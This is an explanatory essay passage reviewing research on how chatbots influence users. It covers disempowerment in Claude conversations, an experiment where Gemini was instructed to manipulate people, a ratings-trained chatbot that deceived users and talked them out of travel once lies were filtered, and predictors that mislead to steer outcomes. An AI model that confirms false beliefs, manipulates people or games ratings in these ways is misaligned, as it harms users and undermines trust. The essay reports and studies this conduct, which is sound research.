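Experiments with simulated users can show what a chatbot might learn from ratings, but not whether real users give such ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They consider a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

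This definition concerns what happens to people rather than what they are able to do. Sharma and colleagues say that someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars hasn't lost empowerment, but Oberman treats a driver who can no longer find the route alone as having lost power.

Transcripts seldom show a person's values, so the researchers mainly looked for *disempowerment potential*, or signs that a conversation could disempower someone. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the transcripts on a four-level scale, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

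Severe potential to distort beliefs, such as confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Signs that beliefs had actually become distorted appeared in 0.048%, and signs that people had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Some people regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. The figures for distorted beliefs and for actions against people's values are probably too low, because many people would never return to the chat to describe what happened. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

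These percentages don't measure performative power, because nobody knows what the same people would have believed or done without Claude. Many of them asked for validation and then built on it, so they may already have held the beliefs that Claude confirmed. The study found apparent influence, but it can't show that Claude was trying to influence them.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which people adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which people acted against their values received a smaller share, probably because many of these people expressed regret. A chatbot trained directly on such ratings might therefore have an incentive to confirm false beliefs. However, users chose whether to rate, and nobody knows how they would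 have rated a more careful reply.

To test one possible incentive more directly, the researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected among them with a *preference model*, which scores replies during training. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not much change the share of disempowering replies. This preference model therefore gave little incentive to produce or avoid such replies, at least on artificial prompts.

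### Influence by design and as a side effect

People can respond to a system that has had no training. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered participants two boxes. Box A always held $1. Participants were told that box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that they would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only box B. The "AI" did not actually compute any predictions.

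In the first study, 41% of participants took only box B, compared with 26% when a random wheel decided its contents. In a larger study, 42% to 45% did so with the AI and 15% with a random mechanism. The label "AI" was enough to change behaviour, so the capacity to change it belonged to the experimenters who chose the label.

In another study, participants played five rounds with an "AI" that always made the same prediction, either "only box B" or "both boxes". The share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because more people facing the "both boxes" prediction took both boxes. Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. Trial and error could also explain it, since box B was always empty for these people. Either way, a fixed prediction became more accurate by changing behaviour, even though no part of the system was optimised for accuracy.

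At the other extreme, experimenters can give a system an explicit goal. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro try to change people's views on public policy, investments and food supplements. The nine studies had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. One version of the model had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another had the same goal but was instead told not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards.

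On public policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Both versions changed people's beliefs more than the cards did, but the difference between the two versions wasn't statistically significant. On some measures for investments and supplements, the first version had the larger effect. How often a model uses manipulative techniques is therefore a poor guide to how much it influences people.

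Both versions had a goal, so this experiment compares two methods of deliberate influence. Separating deliberate influence from influence as a side effect would also have required a version that only answered questions.

### Habit or aim

Even training that rewards influence does not necessarily produce a system that aims at influence, because reinforcement makes rewarded behaviour more common whatever produces it. In the therapy conversations, a habit of encouraging people who seem dependent would earn the same ratings as a plan to win their approval.

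Williams and colleagues looked for evidence of a plan by letting the trained chatbot write private reasoning before it replied. In this reasoning, the chatbot almost always presented the harmful reply as good for the user, and quite often said it was willing to deceive the user for the user's benefit. It rarely expressed openly harmful motives. The researchers don't treat this as proof of intent, because a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces its reply.

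The booking conversations show that the training process can adapt, but they don't show that the finished chatbot would. When the filter removed lies about bookings, the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling. This resembles an agent finding another way to reach its goal, but the new behaviour emerged during training, which reinforced whatever got past the filter and pleased users.

Learned steering can also outlast the incentive that produced it. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) considers a predictor that advises someone choosing between two actions. The first has a 50% chance of a good outcome and the second 25%. If the predictor is honest, the person chooses the first action, and the predictor's expected score on a standard logarithmic scale is −0.69. If it claims that the first action has only a 20% chance, the person chooses the second, and the predictor's expected score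 rises to −0.56 because the second action's outcome is easier to predict.

Hudson's remedy is to score each of two predictors by how much it outperforms the other. Steering the person towards a more predictable outcome would help both equally, so neither gains from it. In a toy environment, predictors trained this way didn't learn to steer. The same training also removed steering that predictors had already learned, faster and more completely than removing the incentive alone. Steering that persists without an incentive looks like a habit, but a slowly fading aim would look much the same.

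Conversely, a system could aim at influence that its training never rewarded. Hudson suggests that a model trained only on historical data might learn to seek accuracy in general. If it later recognized that its predictions could affect the outcome, it might start choosing self-fulfilling predictions.

As with the radio program, changing the conditions could help to tell an aim from a habit. Without training the therapy chatbot further, an experimenter could have it talk to users who seem dependent but say they give high ratings only for frank advice. A chatbot with a fixed habit would keep encouraging them, while one aiming at approval would become frank. But a chatbot that became frank might only have a second habit of doing what users ask, so the experimenter would need to vary the conditions in ways that training had never covered.
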